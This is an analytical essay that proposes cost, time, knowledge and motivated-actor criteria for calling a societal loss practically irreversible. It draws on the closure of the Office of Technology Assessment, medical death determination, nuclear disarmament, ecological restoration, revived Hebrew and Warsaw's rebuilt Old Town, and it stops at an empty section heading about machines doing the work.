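# Criteria for judging when a societal loss has become practically irreversible

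## What "irreversible" means when a society loses something

A loss is practically irreversible when a society could undo it in principle but very probably will not, given the people, means and time available. This differs from absolute irreversibility, where no amount of effort would bring the thing back, and from ordinary damage, which people do repair even when it is very expensive. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have written about irreversible loss since at least the 1970s, mostly about forests, species and the climate. The question of whether a loss can be reversed also arises for institutions, skills and legal protections, and lately for what a society might lose as it hands work and decisions to AI.

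The size of a loss is a poor guide to whether it is irreversible. In August 1945 an atomic bomb killed tens of thousands of people in Hiroshima and flattened most of the city. Those deaths are irreversible, but Hiroshima recovered as a place to live and work, and it now has more than a million residents.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress on science and technology. It had about 150 staff and a budget of $22 million a year when a new Republican majority defunded it in 1995, according to the American Institute of Physics. In a little over two decades it had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Nobody died when it closed, and its budget was a tiny share of federal spending.

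Undoing the closure should be easy, because the law behind the office is still in force and Congress would mainly have to vote the money and re-establish an oversight board and an advisory council. Supporters have been trying since the 2000s. In 2019 the House put $6 million for the office into a spending bill, but the final act left it out. In May 2025, thirty years after the closure, 34 House Democrats backed a request for $6 million, as Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported. The loss may also have been greater than it looked. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* points out that nobody will ever know how much more attention lawmakers might have given to climate change if they had had the office's assessments.

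Philosophers have also distinguished how bad a loss is from how permanent it is. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, asks why people worry much more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about somebody filling in a local pond, when the pond may be gone just as irreversibly. Permanence alone can't explain the difference, so a separate account of what was valuable is needed.

A societal loss occurs when something that members of a society shared or relied on disappears, or declines so much that it no longer does its job. It may be an institution, a skill, a city district or a legal right. Recovery means regaining the same thing (strict recovery) or gaining something that does the same job (functional recovery). A loss is recoverable if the affected society is able and likely to do this within a stated time, however much money or effort it takes. Calling a loss practically irreversible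 is a forecast that the society won't recover it in that time, and the forecast can be wrong.

### The existing definitions

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. If the government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Sunstein concludes that people who stress irreversibility must mean something narrower, either the value of keeping options open or the loss of something unlike anything else.

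But given unlimited time, energy and resources, one could undo the effects of almost any change, in which case nothing is irreversible. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) requires a definition to avoid both results. That seems right, because a word that covers everything or nothing can't help anyone decide what to protect.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), define an action as irreversible if it is infinitely costly to reverse. This simplifies the mathematics, because a planner who develops a valley today has no option to undo the development later. But it excludes nearly every loss that societies argue about. Reopening OTA, for example, has a finite, low price. Arrow and Fisher conceded that the real problem is wider than their definition, as Charles Perrings and William Brock recount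 in their survey of irreversibility in economics. Once finite costs are included, somebody has to decide how high a cost is too high, and for whom, which the infinite-cost definition avoids.

The word "irreversible" causes confusion partly because it has several senses. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what kinds of thing each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. Saying that heat won't return from a room to a cup of tea describes a physical fact without judging it bad. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible is making a prognosis about a patient, and "damage" already implies that something has gone wrong. An investor who calls a factory an irreversible investment means that the money can't be recovered. People who call a societal loss irreversible tend to speak with the certainty of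 physics, though their claim is much closer to a doctor's prognosis. Separating the senses clears up this confusion but doesn't provide a test for when a societal loss is irreversible.

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, gives up the yes-or-no question. Reversibility here is "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system", and it comes in degrees, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. Three variables fill this in:

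1. how long the impacts last;
2. what it costs to revoke the action;
3. how well something else could substitute for what is gone.

Once people decide how good a substitute has to be, they can measure how reversible an action is by the cost of reversing it, which changes over time. Reopening a closed railway line after a month means calling the drivers back, but after thirty years it may mean demolishing houses on the old route.

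This is better than defining irreversibility as infinite cost, and most of what follows depends on treating reversibility as a matter of degree. But none of the three variables covers whether anyone will actually reverse the loss. In OTA's case, the impacts have lasted three decades, which counts against reversibility. The other two variables suggest that the closure is easy to reverse, since reopening the office would cost very little and other agencies can do some of its work, yet it is still closed.

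Pols and Romijn get closer by asking who is affected. On their definition, a change is irreversible for some party X, which may be one person or all of humanity, if it meets three conditions. First, its effects will probably last for X's lifetime or longer. Second, X lacks the capacities and resources to undo them and can't acquire them. Third, the change either destroys something X has reason to think is irreplaceable or creates something X has reason to think has no equivalent. A 99-year lease of Tanzanian land to foreign investors may be reversible for Tanzania but irreversible for the smallholders who farmed it. Pols and Romijn call such changes locally irreversible. They call a change "universally irreversible" only if all of humanity together could not meaningfully reverse it, and their examples include a language that dies with its last speaker.

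A loss can be irreversible for one party and reversible for another, because the definition depends on what a party is able to do. The closure of OTA may well be irreversible for any one of the 34 members who asked for the money in 2025, since none of them can appropriate funds alone. Congress as a body clearly can reverse it, but hasn't. A loss can therefore last for decades even among people who are able to undo it.

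### How scientists use the word

Working scientists have not settled in practice what "irreversible" means. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed natural-science articles on environmental change with human causes in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*. They screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which irreversibility or reversibility played a key role in the argument, the rationale or the results. Of those 91, 74.7% gave no definition. Another 319 articles used the words in passing, and 38.1% of these contained a warning.

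The review excluded work on combined social and ecological systems, so its figures don't measure how scholars of institutions or cultures use the term. There is little reason to expect those scholars to use it better, since Buhr and colleagues describe the notions as under-conceptualized in environmental ethics and environmental social science too.

The review found two senses of "irreversible" in the 91 articles. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible on a timescale that matters to people, such as a human lifetime, though it might reverse over a longer period. In the categorical sense, the change can never be reversed, as with extinction. Practical irreversibility is relative, but it depends on money, know-how and political will as well as time.

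Even within the relative sense, the wording matters a lot. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two glossary entries from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In its fifth assessment report, a changed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, it is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Both definitions can be applied to cities by replacing natural recovery with rebuilding. A bomb destroys in seconds what takes years to rebuild, so under the older definition every bombed city would be an irreversible loss, including Hiroshima. Under the newer one, the answer depends on which time scale someone picks and why, which is harder to settle but is the right question to ask.

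### Hysteresis

Many of these articles deal with systems that show hysteresis, which is the property of not returning to an earlier state when the cause of the change goes away. A shallow lake is the usual illustration. Fertilizer washes in from the surrounding fields, and for years the water stays clear. Then the inflow passes some level, say 10 units a year, and algae take over. The farmers cut back to 9 and nothing improves, because the murky water has killed the plants that used to hold the sediment down, and without them the lake keeps itself murky. It may clear only when the inflow falls to 4. (The numbers are invented, but real lakes do behave this way.)

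Whether the murky lake counts as irreversible depends on the definition. In the definitions that Buhr and colleagues collected, the climate scientist Tim Lenton calls a change irreversible when recovery requires a larger change in the cause than returning it below the tipping point, which makes the lake irreversible at 9 units. Gordon and colleagues use the word only when no shift back is possible, so by their definition the lake only shows hysteresis. Rosier and colleagues used "permanently irreversible" to distinguish the two cases.

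Societies, like the lake, can fail to recover after the cause of a loss is gone. The Republican majority of 1995 closed OTA, and Democrats have since held the House, the Senate and the presidency together twice without reopening it. The cause may never really have gone away, since members of both parties dislike being seen to spend money on Congress itself. But reopening an agency is a different political task from keeping one open, and a majority that would never have closed OTA may not bother to revive it.

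### Why the line matters

Much planning relies on resilience, which includes the ability to recover. One definition in Fraunhofer's *System Resilience* describes a system that can withstand a major disruption and "recover at acceptable time, cost and risks". A planner who relies on this accepts some damage and spends money on repair crews, reserves and insurance. This is often sensible, because preventing every possible harm would cost far more, but it assumes that somebody will repair the damage. That assumption is false for a practically irreversible loss, so the money is better spent on preventing the loss or catching it while it is still small.

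A loss is worse when it damages a society's ability to recover. Pols and Romijn observe that irreversible harms often leave a community less able to resist or adapt to later ones, so each loss makes the next more likely to be permanent. The main remedy left in such cases is compensation. Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023) concludes that if large parts of the Earth system change permanently, institutions that pay for loss and damage will matter much more than governments now recognise.

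The opposite mistake also does harm, because a government that judges a recoverable loss irreversible stops trying to recover it. Buhr and colleagues note that "irreversible" can mean that the people involved have decided the effects are too costly to reverse, and that the label can influence whether managers intervene at all. Something close to this happened with OTA. A panel of the National Academy of Public Administration advised against reviving the office and, according to Physics Today, gave heavy weight to the fact that Congress had done without one for 25 years.

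So a great deal depends on a distinction that the existing definitions draw only in part. Cost and time are already in them. Knowledge appears at most as one of the "capacities" a party might lack, and the question of whether anyone will act hardly appears at all. That gives four candidate criteria for judging that a loss has become practically irreversible:

1. Cost: restoring the thing would take more than the society can or will give up, including the benefits of whatever has replaced it.
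2. Time: restoration would take longer than decision-makers are likely to keep working at it.
3. Knowledge: nobody still knows how to rebuild the thing, and the surviving records aren't enough to relearn it from.
4. Motivated actors: no person or organisation both wants the thing back and has enough power to work for it.

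## "Cannot be reversed" and "will not be reversed"

People call a loss "irreversible" both when nobody can undo it and when those who could undo it won't. The difference matters a great deal when somebody has to act on the word. Doctors who declare patients dead and diplomats who want countries to give up nuclear weapons for good have both had to separate the two meanings.

### How doctors declare death

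Most US states have adopted the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1980. It defines a person as dead after "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or of all functions of the entire brain (Parent and Turi, 2020, *Death's Troubled Relationship With the Law*).

The part about circulation is very hard to apply literally. To learn that a patient's stopped heart can't be restarted, a doctor would have to try and fail, or wait until so much time has passed that resuscitation never works on anyone. Doctors do neither when a dying patient has refused resuscitation, but they still declare death.

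In *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010), the neurologist James Bernat explains that doctors determining death test whether a loss of function is permanent, rather than whether it is irreversible. A loss is irreversible if it cannot reverse, and permanent if it will not reverse. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* defines the terms more fully. An irreversible loss is one that no known technology could restore, whatever anyone intends. A permanent loss won't reverse by itself, and doctors have decided not to reverse it. Every irreversible loss is therefore permanent, but somebody might still be able to reverse a permanent one.

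The reasoning is easiest to follow in organ donation. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons must not start removing organs before the patient has died, but the organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing. Suppose a patient has a devastating brain injury, and the doctors and family agree to stop treatment. The doctors turn off the ventilator, and after a while breathing and circulation stop. They then wait, usually for five minutes but in some American hospitals for two, in case the heart restarts by itself. If it doesn't, they conclude that circulation won't return on its own, and they declare death because everyone has already agreed not to try to restart it. The loss of circulation is then permanent, meaning it will not be reversed. The brain is getting no oxygen, so soon nobody could revive the patient even if they wanted to. Bernat calls permanence a "perfect surrogate indicator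 for irreversibility" because it leads to irreversibility so quickly and surely.

The evidence that the heart won't restart by itself is fairly thin. As den Hartogh (2019) recounts in *When are you dead enough to be a donor?*, the two-minute wait relied on a belief that no heart had ever restarted more than 65 seconds after doctors declared death. A systematic review in 2010 found reliable reports of restarts up to seven minutes after doctors gave up on resuscitation. It found none in patients whose doctors had simply withdrawn treatment, though a later study found a few, all within the first minute. The review had only eight observations.

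### The objection from intentions

Death seems to be a fact about a body, but Bernat's test makes it depend partly on what other people plan to do. Den Hartogh considers two patients in the same physical condition. On Bernat's test, the patient whose doctors intend to resuscitate is alive, and the one whose doctors intend to leave the heart alone is dead. This is hard to believe, and it also undermines the dead donor rule, which is supposed to protect patients from their doctors' decisions. Den Hartogh borrows a comparison from the philosopher Don Marquis, who points out that fine china is still fragile even if everyone firmly intends not to break it. A permanent loss soon becomes irreversible, but predicting that it will doesn't make it irreversible now, so on this view the doctors should wait a bit longer.

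Available technology causes a similar problem, making "cannot" nearly as ambiguous as "will not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* describes a patient whose circulation could restart only with a bypass machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the hospital has no such machine, the doctors can't reverse the patient's condition in practice. If it has one but the patient has refused resuscitation, they can't ethically use it. If they know the machine would make no difference, they can't reverse the condition in a third sense.

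Den Hartogh accepts part of this. He defines a loss as irreversible if reversing it would break the laws of nature, given the patient's actual condition and existing technology. So the same injury could be irreversible in 1940 and reversible today. That seems acceptable, because a doctor can't change which machines exist by making a different plan.

Parent and Turi defend the doctors by conceding that "irreversible" is the wrong word. They would rewrite the law to require permanent cessation, since that is what doctors establish, and would have doctors be open about what it means. They argue that insisting on true irreversibility would give families false hope and use up care that other patients need. Their defense depends on doctors being able to show that the attempts they didn't make would not have restored anything meaningful, such as the ability to interact with the world.

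Den Hartogh seems right that "permanent" is not a kind of "irreversible", and that using one word for the other misleads people. But this is mostly an objection to the label. He still defends the five-minute wait, arguing that the capacity that has to be lost is breathing *unaided*, which a ventilator doesn't restore. The doctors' forecast is very good because it has to hold for only a few minutes before the loss becomes biologically irreversible, and because the people making it also decide whether to resuscitate.

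Neither reason applies to most societal losses. Congress could still reopen OTA after three decades, because nothing has made that impossible in the way that loss of oxygen quickly makes it impossible to revive a brain. And someone who predicts that Congress will leave OTA closed has no control over its future members. So an observer, unlike a doctor, can't treat "they won't restore it" as a reliable sign that they can't.

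The objection about intentions is serious for death because death is supposed to be a condition of the patient. It is less serious for societal losses, because whether a loss is practically irreversible already depends partly on the people who might restore what was lost. The judgment should therefore change when their intentions do.

### Why disarmament is always reversible

Diplomats have faced the same problem with the opposite aim, since they want to make nuclear disarmament as hard to reverse as possible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its members to work towards disarmament but does not contain the word "irreversibility". According to a UN-published working paper for one of the treaty's review conferences, the word first entered an agreed final document in 2000. Governments endorsed the principle without agreeing on what it meant.

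Switzerland later paid for two studies of the question. One of them, *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), came from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on checking whether countries keep to treaties. The study found the dictionary definition of irreversible, "cannot be undone", to be of no use, because a country that has given up all its nuclear weapons can build them again if it has the will and the resources. It instead adopted Sunstein's question of how much a reversal would cost, and treated irreversibility as a scale of cost and difficulty.

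They placed five end states on this scale, each harder to reverse than the one before. At the lowest, a country has dismantled its warheads and stopped producing fissile material for weapons (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes). At the highest, it has abandoned its nuclear infrastructure altogether. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, divide the five into three that rely on inspectors watching closely for any diversion of fissile material and two that eliminate production facilities such as enrichment and reprocessing plants.

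Short of giving up everything nuclear, a country near the top of the scale would have:

- destroyed the fissile parts of its old warheads;
- disposed of all its other weapons-usable material;
- closed or converted the factories that shape and assemble warheads;
- eliminated or severely disabled its enrichment and reprocessing plants;
- put all remaining fissile material under international safeguards;
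- scrapped or converted its delivery vehicles.

Fissile material matters most because no facility can make a weapon without it. A country with the material but no assembly plant can rearm more easily than one with an assembly plant but no material. Closing an enrichment plant achieves little if the country already has a large stockpile.

Some actions are much easier to take than to reverse. The core of a modern nuclear warhead is a "pit", a hollow sphere of fissile material with a tiny tube running into it. Cliff and colleagues describe a proposal by the nuclear policy expert Matthew Bunn to feed steel wire down the tube until the pit is full of tangled wire and can no longer explode. In principle, this could disable thousands of warheads in a few weeks. A country could reverse it, but it would have to take each warhead apart, cut open the pit, remove the wire, remake the pit and reassemble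 the warhead, which would be slow and expensive.

Mayhew and colleagues, working for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, estimated roughly how long it would take to reverse disarmament. They divided disarmament into nine steps and rated how much each contributes to irreversibility, generally defining rearmament as building ten or more weapons.

| Step | Contribution to irreversibility | What reversal would take |
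|---|---|---|
| Take warheads off delivery vehicles and disable the vehicles | Limited | Fairly easy technically |
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | Easy technically, but inspectors would notice |
| Destroy pits | Moderate | Months to a year with a working pit factory, otherwise years |
| Stop producing pits | Moderate | Months or years for about 10 to 100 pits |
| Destroy or disable pit factories | Significant | Several years |
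| Turn fissile material into forms unfit for weapons | Significant | At least two to five years |
| Destroy or disable military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors | Significant | About five years, less with a large civil industry |
| Stop funding weapons design laboratories | Significant | No single estimate; heavy funding would shorten it |
| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants, civil ones included | Significant | Five to ten years, perhaps longer |

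The steps add up, so a country that took all nine would find it much harder to rearm than any single row suggests. Even so, Mayhew and colleagues conclude that on purely technical grounds no nuclear disarmament is irreversible. A government willing to accept the political, economic and security consequences can rebuild, even if some of the old skills have faded. They point out that the Manhattan Project started with almost no nuclear infrastructure or prior knowledge and produced the first bombs in about four years, because the United States made an all-out effort. That is shorter than the estimate in the last row, so even the technical figures depend on how hard a government is assumed to try.

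Whether a loss is reversed therefore depends on more than cost and time. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, distinguishes the capacity to rearm, meaning the materials, expertise and infrastructure, from the intent to do so. Intent can change much faster than capacity. According to a background paper for a conference at Wilton Park (2023), a British venue for diplomatic meetings, threat perceptions and political priorities sometimes shift rapidly and unexpectedly. Mayhew and colleagues consulted officials from countries with and without nuclear weapons. One respondent from a nuclear-weapon state thought that any of the proposed ways of removing fissile material from weapons programmes would be reversible if national policy were reversed.

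Two closures of nuclear test sites show how much intent matters. France dismantled its Pacific test centre, declared the step irreversible and invited an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mission. In 2018 North Korea announced that it had destroyed its site at Punggye-ri, but it admitted only foreign journalists, not technical observers, and didn't declare the step irreversible. Mayhew and colleagues report that observers now suspect North Korea of rebuilding the site. The French declaration gave other governments better evidence of what France intended, though it didn't make the site any harder to rebuild.

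The IAEA can stop tracking nuclear material once the material is "practically irrecoverable". Member states discussing the future rules in 1964 argued that economics should count, since some recovery methods might be technically feasible but economically unacceptable. Nobody has managed to define the phrase precisely. Consultants who tried in 1989 couldn't say what "uneconomic to recover" would mean in practice, or account for how much plutonium content varies between wastes. Inspectors can still work with a practical standard, but someone has to apply it case by case.

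### Is the word misleading?

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, thinks the disarmament community should stop demanding irreversibility. In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), he calls the term dishonest. He argues that if people could build nuclear weapons from scratch once, they can do it again, and more easily, because now everyone knows it's possible. It is reasonable to ask how long rearming would take and how much it would cost, but the answers are matters of degree, and "irreversible" sounds like a yes-or-no word. He also argues that it makes no moral sense to demand something impossible.

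Ford also doubts that irreversibility would be good. When the United States cut its arsenal after the Cold War, it kept some retired warheads in storage in case relations worsened. Ford argues that without this reserve, the country would have cut more slowly and perhaps stopped sooner. Mayhew and colleagues cite Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams, who call the same problem in treaties the "irreversibility paradox", because a withdrawal clause makes an agreement easier to reverse but countries are less likely to join without one.

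Ritchie would keep the word "irreversibility". Nobody can guarantee that a country will never rearm, so he adopts a distinction between "total" irreversibility, which is unattainable, and "adequate" irreversibility, which countries can increase step by step. He treats irreversibility as what Kant called a regulative ideal, a standard people can approach without ever reaching.

This is a reasonable defence of a goal, but it doesn't help much with societal losses, where "irreversible" is a diagnosis and not something people are trying to achieve. For losses, a simpler defence is that many useful yes-or-no words mark a point on a scale. Bridges are more or less safe, but an engineer can honestly call one unsafe if they can say what load it would fail under and why that is too low. Ford's complaint is fair against people who call a loss irreversible without giving such details. It has much less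 force against "practically irreversible" if whoever uses the phrase says where the line is.

### What a forecast about choices has to include

Calling a loss practically irreversible is partly a prediction about what people will decide, so it has to specify which people, not just "society". In a hospital, these are the patient, the family and a few doctors, all of whom are present. For a closed government office, they are future legislators, many of whom have not yet stood for election. Ford notes that South Africa gave up its bombs during the transition from apartheid to majority rule, and that Argentina and Brazil ended their weapons programmes as they moved from military dictatorship to democracy. A forecast based only on the earlier rulers' intentions would have been badly wrong in all three countries.

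Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Parent and Turi describe how this could happen in medicine: the patient is dead because treatment won't help, and treatment won't help because the patient is dead. A forecast about an institution can come true by changing people's behaviour. Supporters hear that the cause is hopeless and stop campaigning, legislators stop hearing from them, and the institution stays closed. A warning can also alarm people enough that they act and prove it wrong.

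The condition that Parent and Turi set for doctors is a good safeguard here because it requires asking what an attempt would have achieved, separately from whether anyone will make one. The chance of recovery is roughly the chance of a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that such an attempt succeeds. If one lost institution has a 10% chance of a serious attempt, which would succeed 90% of the time, and another has a 90% chance of an attempt, which would succeed 10% of the time, both have a 9% chance of recovery. But the first needs people to campaign for it, while the second needs somebody to work out how to rebuild it. OTA is clearly more like the first. A forecaster should also have reasons that would hold even if nobody had heard the forecast, such as the fact that members of both parties dislike being seen to spend money on Congress. It isn't enough that everybody says the office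 is never coming back.

The forecast needs a period as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each two-year Congress has a 2% chance of reopening OTA. The chance that it stays closed is then about 90% over ten years, but only 36% over a century. The same closure might count as practically irreversible for somebody planning the next decade and not for somebody writing a constitution. (Real chances don't stay constant, of course. They may fall as supporters retire, or jump after a scandal.)

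Finally, a claim that a loss will not be reversed needs a probability. Den Hartogh separates the claim that a patient's loss is irreversible from the doctor's confidence in it, because a fact about the patient's body makes the claim true or false. No such fact about today's Congress settles what later Congresses will do, so the probability belongs in the claim itself. One reader could take "very probably" to mean 80% and another 99%. How high the probability should be depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

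The claim "The closure of OTA is irreversible" is therefore too vague to test. A testable version includes an agent, a period and a probability, such as "There is a 90% chance that Congress will not fund OTA before the end of 2036." People can argue about the probability now and check after 2036 whether Congress funded OTA.

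## What would count as getting it back

All four criteria depend on what would count as getting the lost thing back. Nobody can say what a restoration would cost, how long it would take, who knows how to do it or who wants it without knowing what the finished result would be. Suppose two people bet on whether Congress will fund OTA before the end of 2036. In 2030, Congress gives $6 million to a new technology unit inside the Library of Congress, with a different name, a third as many staff as OTA had and no oversight board of its own. The two agree on these facts but not on who won, because they never settled what would count as getting the office back.

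Strict recovery of OTA would mean restoring the same office under the same law. Functional recovery would mean that Congress once again gets technical advice as good as OTA's. For Verbruggen, how well one thing can substitute for another depends on the relative weight people give to strict identity and function. The choice matters because reviving OTA and getting good advice from any source would cost different amounts.

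People can easily define a lost function too narrowly. After an earthquake in the Marathwada region of India, agencies built new villages with city-like layouts. Jigyasu (2022) recounts in *Post-Disaster Recovery of Cultural Heritage* that residents tended to move back to their traditional houses or alter the new ones until they resembled the old. The new villages provided shelter, which was only part of what people had lost.

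### The old level or the old path

Recovery can mean a return to the level before the loss, or a return to the path that would have followed without it. Suppose a port handles 100 ships a week, and its traffic is growing by 2% a year when a war cuts traffic to 60 ships. If traffic then grows by 4% a year, the port is back to 100 ships after about 13 years, but without the war it would be handling about 129 by then. It catches up with that path only after about 26 years. If traffic instead grows at the old 2% after the war, the port takes about 26 years to get back to 100 ships and never catches up with the path.

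Even a port that rejoins the path doesn't get back the visits it missed. The delayed Alaskan oil in Sunstein's example is a loss of this kind. If recovery had to include these interim losses, no loss would be recoverable, so it seems best to count them when judging how bad a loss was but not when judging whether it is over.

The level before the loss is usually the better baseline, because people can check it against records. The path things would have followed is a guess, since the port's growth might have stalled anyway. Hiroshima passed its pre-war population long ago, but nobody can know how big it would otherwise have become. The path matters more when people valued the growth itself, as with a field of research that was making rapid progress.

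Sometimes the old level is a bad target. Jigyasu notes that a town rebuilt exactly as it was will have the same weaknesses that let the disaster destroy it. After the Great Fire of 1666, London kept its medieval street plan but filled it with new buildings. The *Warsaw Recommendation on Recovery and Reconstruction of Cultural Heritage* (2018), a set of principles from a conference of 200 participants, issued by Poland's national heritage institute (NID), therefore refers to "restoring or improving" what a community had. This is sensible advice for builders but too loose for a test of recovery, since a government could call almost any new development an improvement.

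### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible harm lead to different ideas of what a society would have to get back.

The first concerns flexibility. An investor may buy land with gold in it even though mining would cost more than the gold is worth, because the cost may fall. The investor is paying for the option to mine later. Arrow and Fisher applied the same reasoning to a redwood forest that a government could either preserve or open to loggers. Suppose logging is worth 10, while the forest will turn out to be worth either 4 or 14, with equal chances. Its expected value is 9, so a government that has to decide today should log. But suppose the government can wait a year and learn the forest's value. It will then log and get 10 if the forest is worth 4, and keep the forest if it is worth 14. The average is 12, so a government that logs today gives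 up an option worth up to 2.

On this view, a society has recovered when it can choose again, whatever it then chooses. Sunstein adds that flexibility isn't always worth having, since a constitution works partly by taking choices away from later governments.

The second conception concerns unique things. When people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they mean that the loss is large and permanent, and also that neither money nor any other good would make up for it. This doesn't make the species infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect a species, just as they will pay only so much to visit a friend without thinking the friend is worth that sum. For losses like this, functional recovery doesn't help much, because no substitute can replace what was lost.

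The Office of Technology Assessment doesn't fit either conception well, since Congress can still reopen it and the office was replaceable. Congress mostly lost thirty years of advice.

### Can a restored thing be worth as much?

In *Faking Nature*, Elliot (1982) discusses a mining company that wants to dig up coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to restore them afterwards. The promise relies on what Elliot calls the "restoration thesis", the claim that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying the original. Elliot rejects this claim, even assuming the company could restore the dunes so well that nobody could tell the difference.

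The argument relies on comparisons with art. In one, the local council needs to lay a sewer where a fragile sculpture stands in your garden. It can't move the sculpture without breaking it, so it offers you an exact replica. You might prefer the replica to nothing, but you probably wouldn't accept it as full compensation, because you valued an object with a particular history. Elliot argues that wilderness is similar, because part of its value comes from an unbroken connection with a past that people didn't shape, which engineers can't rebuild. It follows that people can lose something without noticing. If a thief swaps your Vermeer for a perfect copy, you are worse off even if you never find out.

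Elliot concedes that this is only one of many values and that others can outweigh it. A replanted forest is still far better than a plastic one.

The philosopher Peter Losin objected that forgery is a kind of deception and restoration isn't. His review of *Faking Nature* (1986) suggests repairing the Sistine Chapel ceiling as a fairer comparison. This doesn't quite answer Elliot, since the council in the sculpture case deceives nobody. Losin's better objections are that people can value something that isn't valuable, and that humans are part of nature, so it is unclear why their touch should always reduce an area's worth.

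Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature*, distinguishes between restorers who promise repairs to get permission for damage and those who repair damage already done. Elliot's argument works against the mining company, but volunteers cleaning up an old strip mine are more like people mending a painting. Light imagines a three-panel painting whose middle panel is damaged in transit. A skilled restorer repairs the panel so that it connects the outer two again. Since people value the whole painting, it would be odd to value the middle panel as a fake.

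But Light concedes the philosopher Mark Sagoff's point that Michelangelo's restored *Pietà* is no longer simply a Michelangelo. A man hit the sculpture fifteen times with a hammer in 1972, and the Vatican's restorers used a plaster cast to replace what they couldn't reattach. Most ecological restoration also adds new parts, so on this view it can't fully return the original value either, however good the restorers' motives.

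Elliot seems right about some things but wrong about others, such as a water main, which nobody would mind replacing with a perfect replica. This suggests deciding how much weight to give strict identity by asking whether the people who had the thing before the loss, knowing all the facts, would accept a perfect replica as a full replacement. Their opinion matters more than that of their grandchildren, who may have stopped missing it.

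### Is revived Hebrew the same language?

By the second century AD, Hebrew was no longer anyone's native language. For the next 1,700 years Jews prayed and wrote in it, and occasionally used it to talk to Jews from other countries. In the late nineteenth century Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and other enthusiasts in Palestine set out to make it a native language again. By the early twentieth century a community was speaking it, and it is now the native language of most Israeli Jews.

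The revival of Hebrew is about as complete a recovery as one could ask for by a functional standard, but it is doubtful by a strict one. Zuckermann (2009), in *Hybridity versus Revivability*, argues that the revivalists, nearly all native Yiddish speakers, unintentionally produced a hybrid of Hebrew and Yiddish. The word forms are mostly Hebrew, but many of the patterns are European. Older Hebrew, for example, used different forms of "ten" before "girls" and "boys", while Israelis commonly use the same form for both. Zuckermann calls the language "Israeli", though the more usual view among scholars is still that it is revived Hebrew.

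Today's Hebrew is not the Hebrew of the Bible, which Ben-Yehuda would have liked people to speak, but that is a harsh standard because 1,700 years of ordinary use would have changed the language too. Nobody knows what it would have become, so we can't compare today's Hebrew with that. Zuckermann's stronger point is that other old languages changed while parents kept passing them on to their children, whereas Hebrew stopped being passed on this way. This is Elliot's argument about origins again, and how much it matters depends on whether people wanted a language for everyday life or an unbroken inheritance.

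Hebrew's revivalists had enormous motivation and an extensive written record, more than most people trying to revive an Aboriginal Australian language have. If even they couldn't recover the old grammar, others probably won't. CORDIS's *The emergence of Modern Hebrew as a case-study of linguistic discontinuity*, a report on an EU-funded project, goes further, arguing that reviving any language requires speakers to create a new grammar. So when Pols and Romijn call the death of a language irreversible, they are probably right about strict recovery, but Hebrew shows that functional recovery is possible.

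### Warsaw's Old Town

The Second World War destroyed about 85% of Warsaw's historic centre, and Poles rebuilt it between 1945 and 1966. They relied partly on the Venetian artist Bernardo Bellotto's eighteenth-century paintings of the city. Planners included photographs of five of these paintings in documents they prepared for a Soviet delegation in October 1945 (Janiszewska-Cardone, 2022).

Bellotto liked to improve on what he saw, according to 99% Invisible's *New Old Town*. Steadman notes in *Bellotto and bomb damage* that the builders copied one of his paintings when they rebuilt John's House on Castle Square, though a pre-war photograph shows that he had painted the house inaccurately. So the Old Town isn't a strict recovery of the Warsaw of 1939, and parts of it don't match the city at any earlier time either.

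UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, had to decide whether this mattered when Poland proposed the centre for its World Heritage List, which required sites to be authentic. Its advisers first doubted that the site qualified but later recommended it (Cameron, 2008, *From Warsaw to Mostar*). The committee's executive group was divided in 1979, and one expert asked whether a twentieth-century reconstruction could qualify on grounds of history rather than art. In 1980 the committee listed Warsaw as a symbol of an "exceptionally successful and identical reconstruction" and tried to rule out further reconstructions. It also tightened its rules to accept reconstruction only with complete documentation and no guesswork, which Cameron considers technically impossible.

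In the official reasons for listing Warsaw's old town, as zabytek.pl reproduces them, UNESCO praises the scale of the rebuilding and the nation's determination. It was honouring something new, not ruling that the old town had come back. Elliot claims that origins affect value, and in Warsaw they add to it, because people value these houses partly for who rebuilt them and why.

Warsaw got back a historic centre that its people recognise as theirs, which is probably what most of them wanted, but not the original walls or the civilians murdered in 1944, more than 150,000 by NID's count.

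### When a machine does the work

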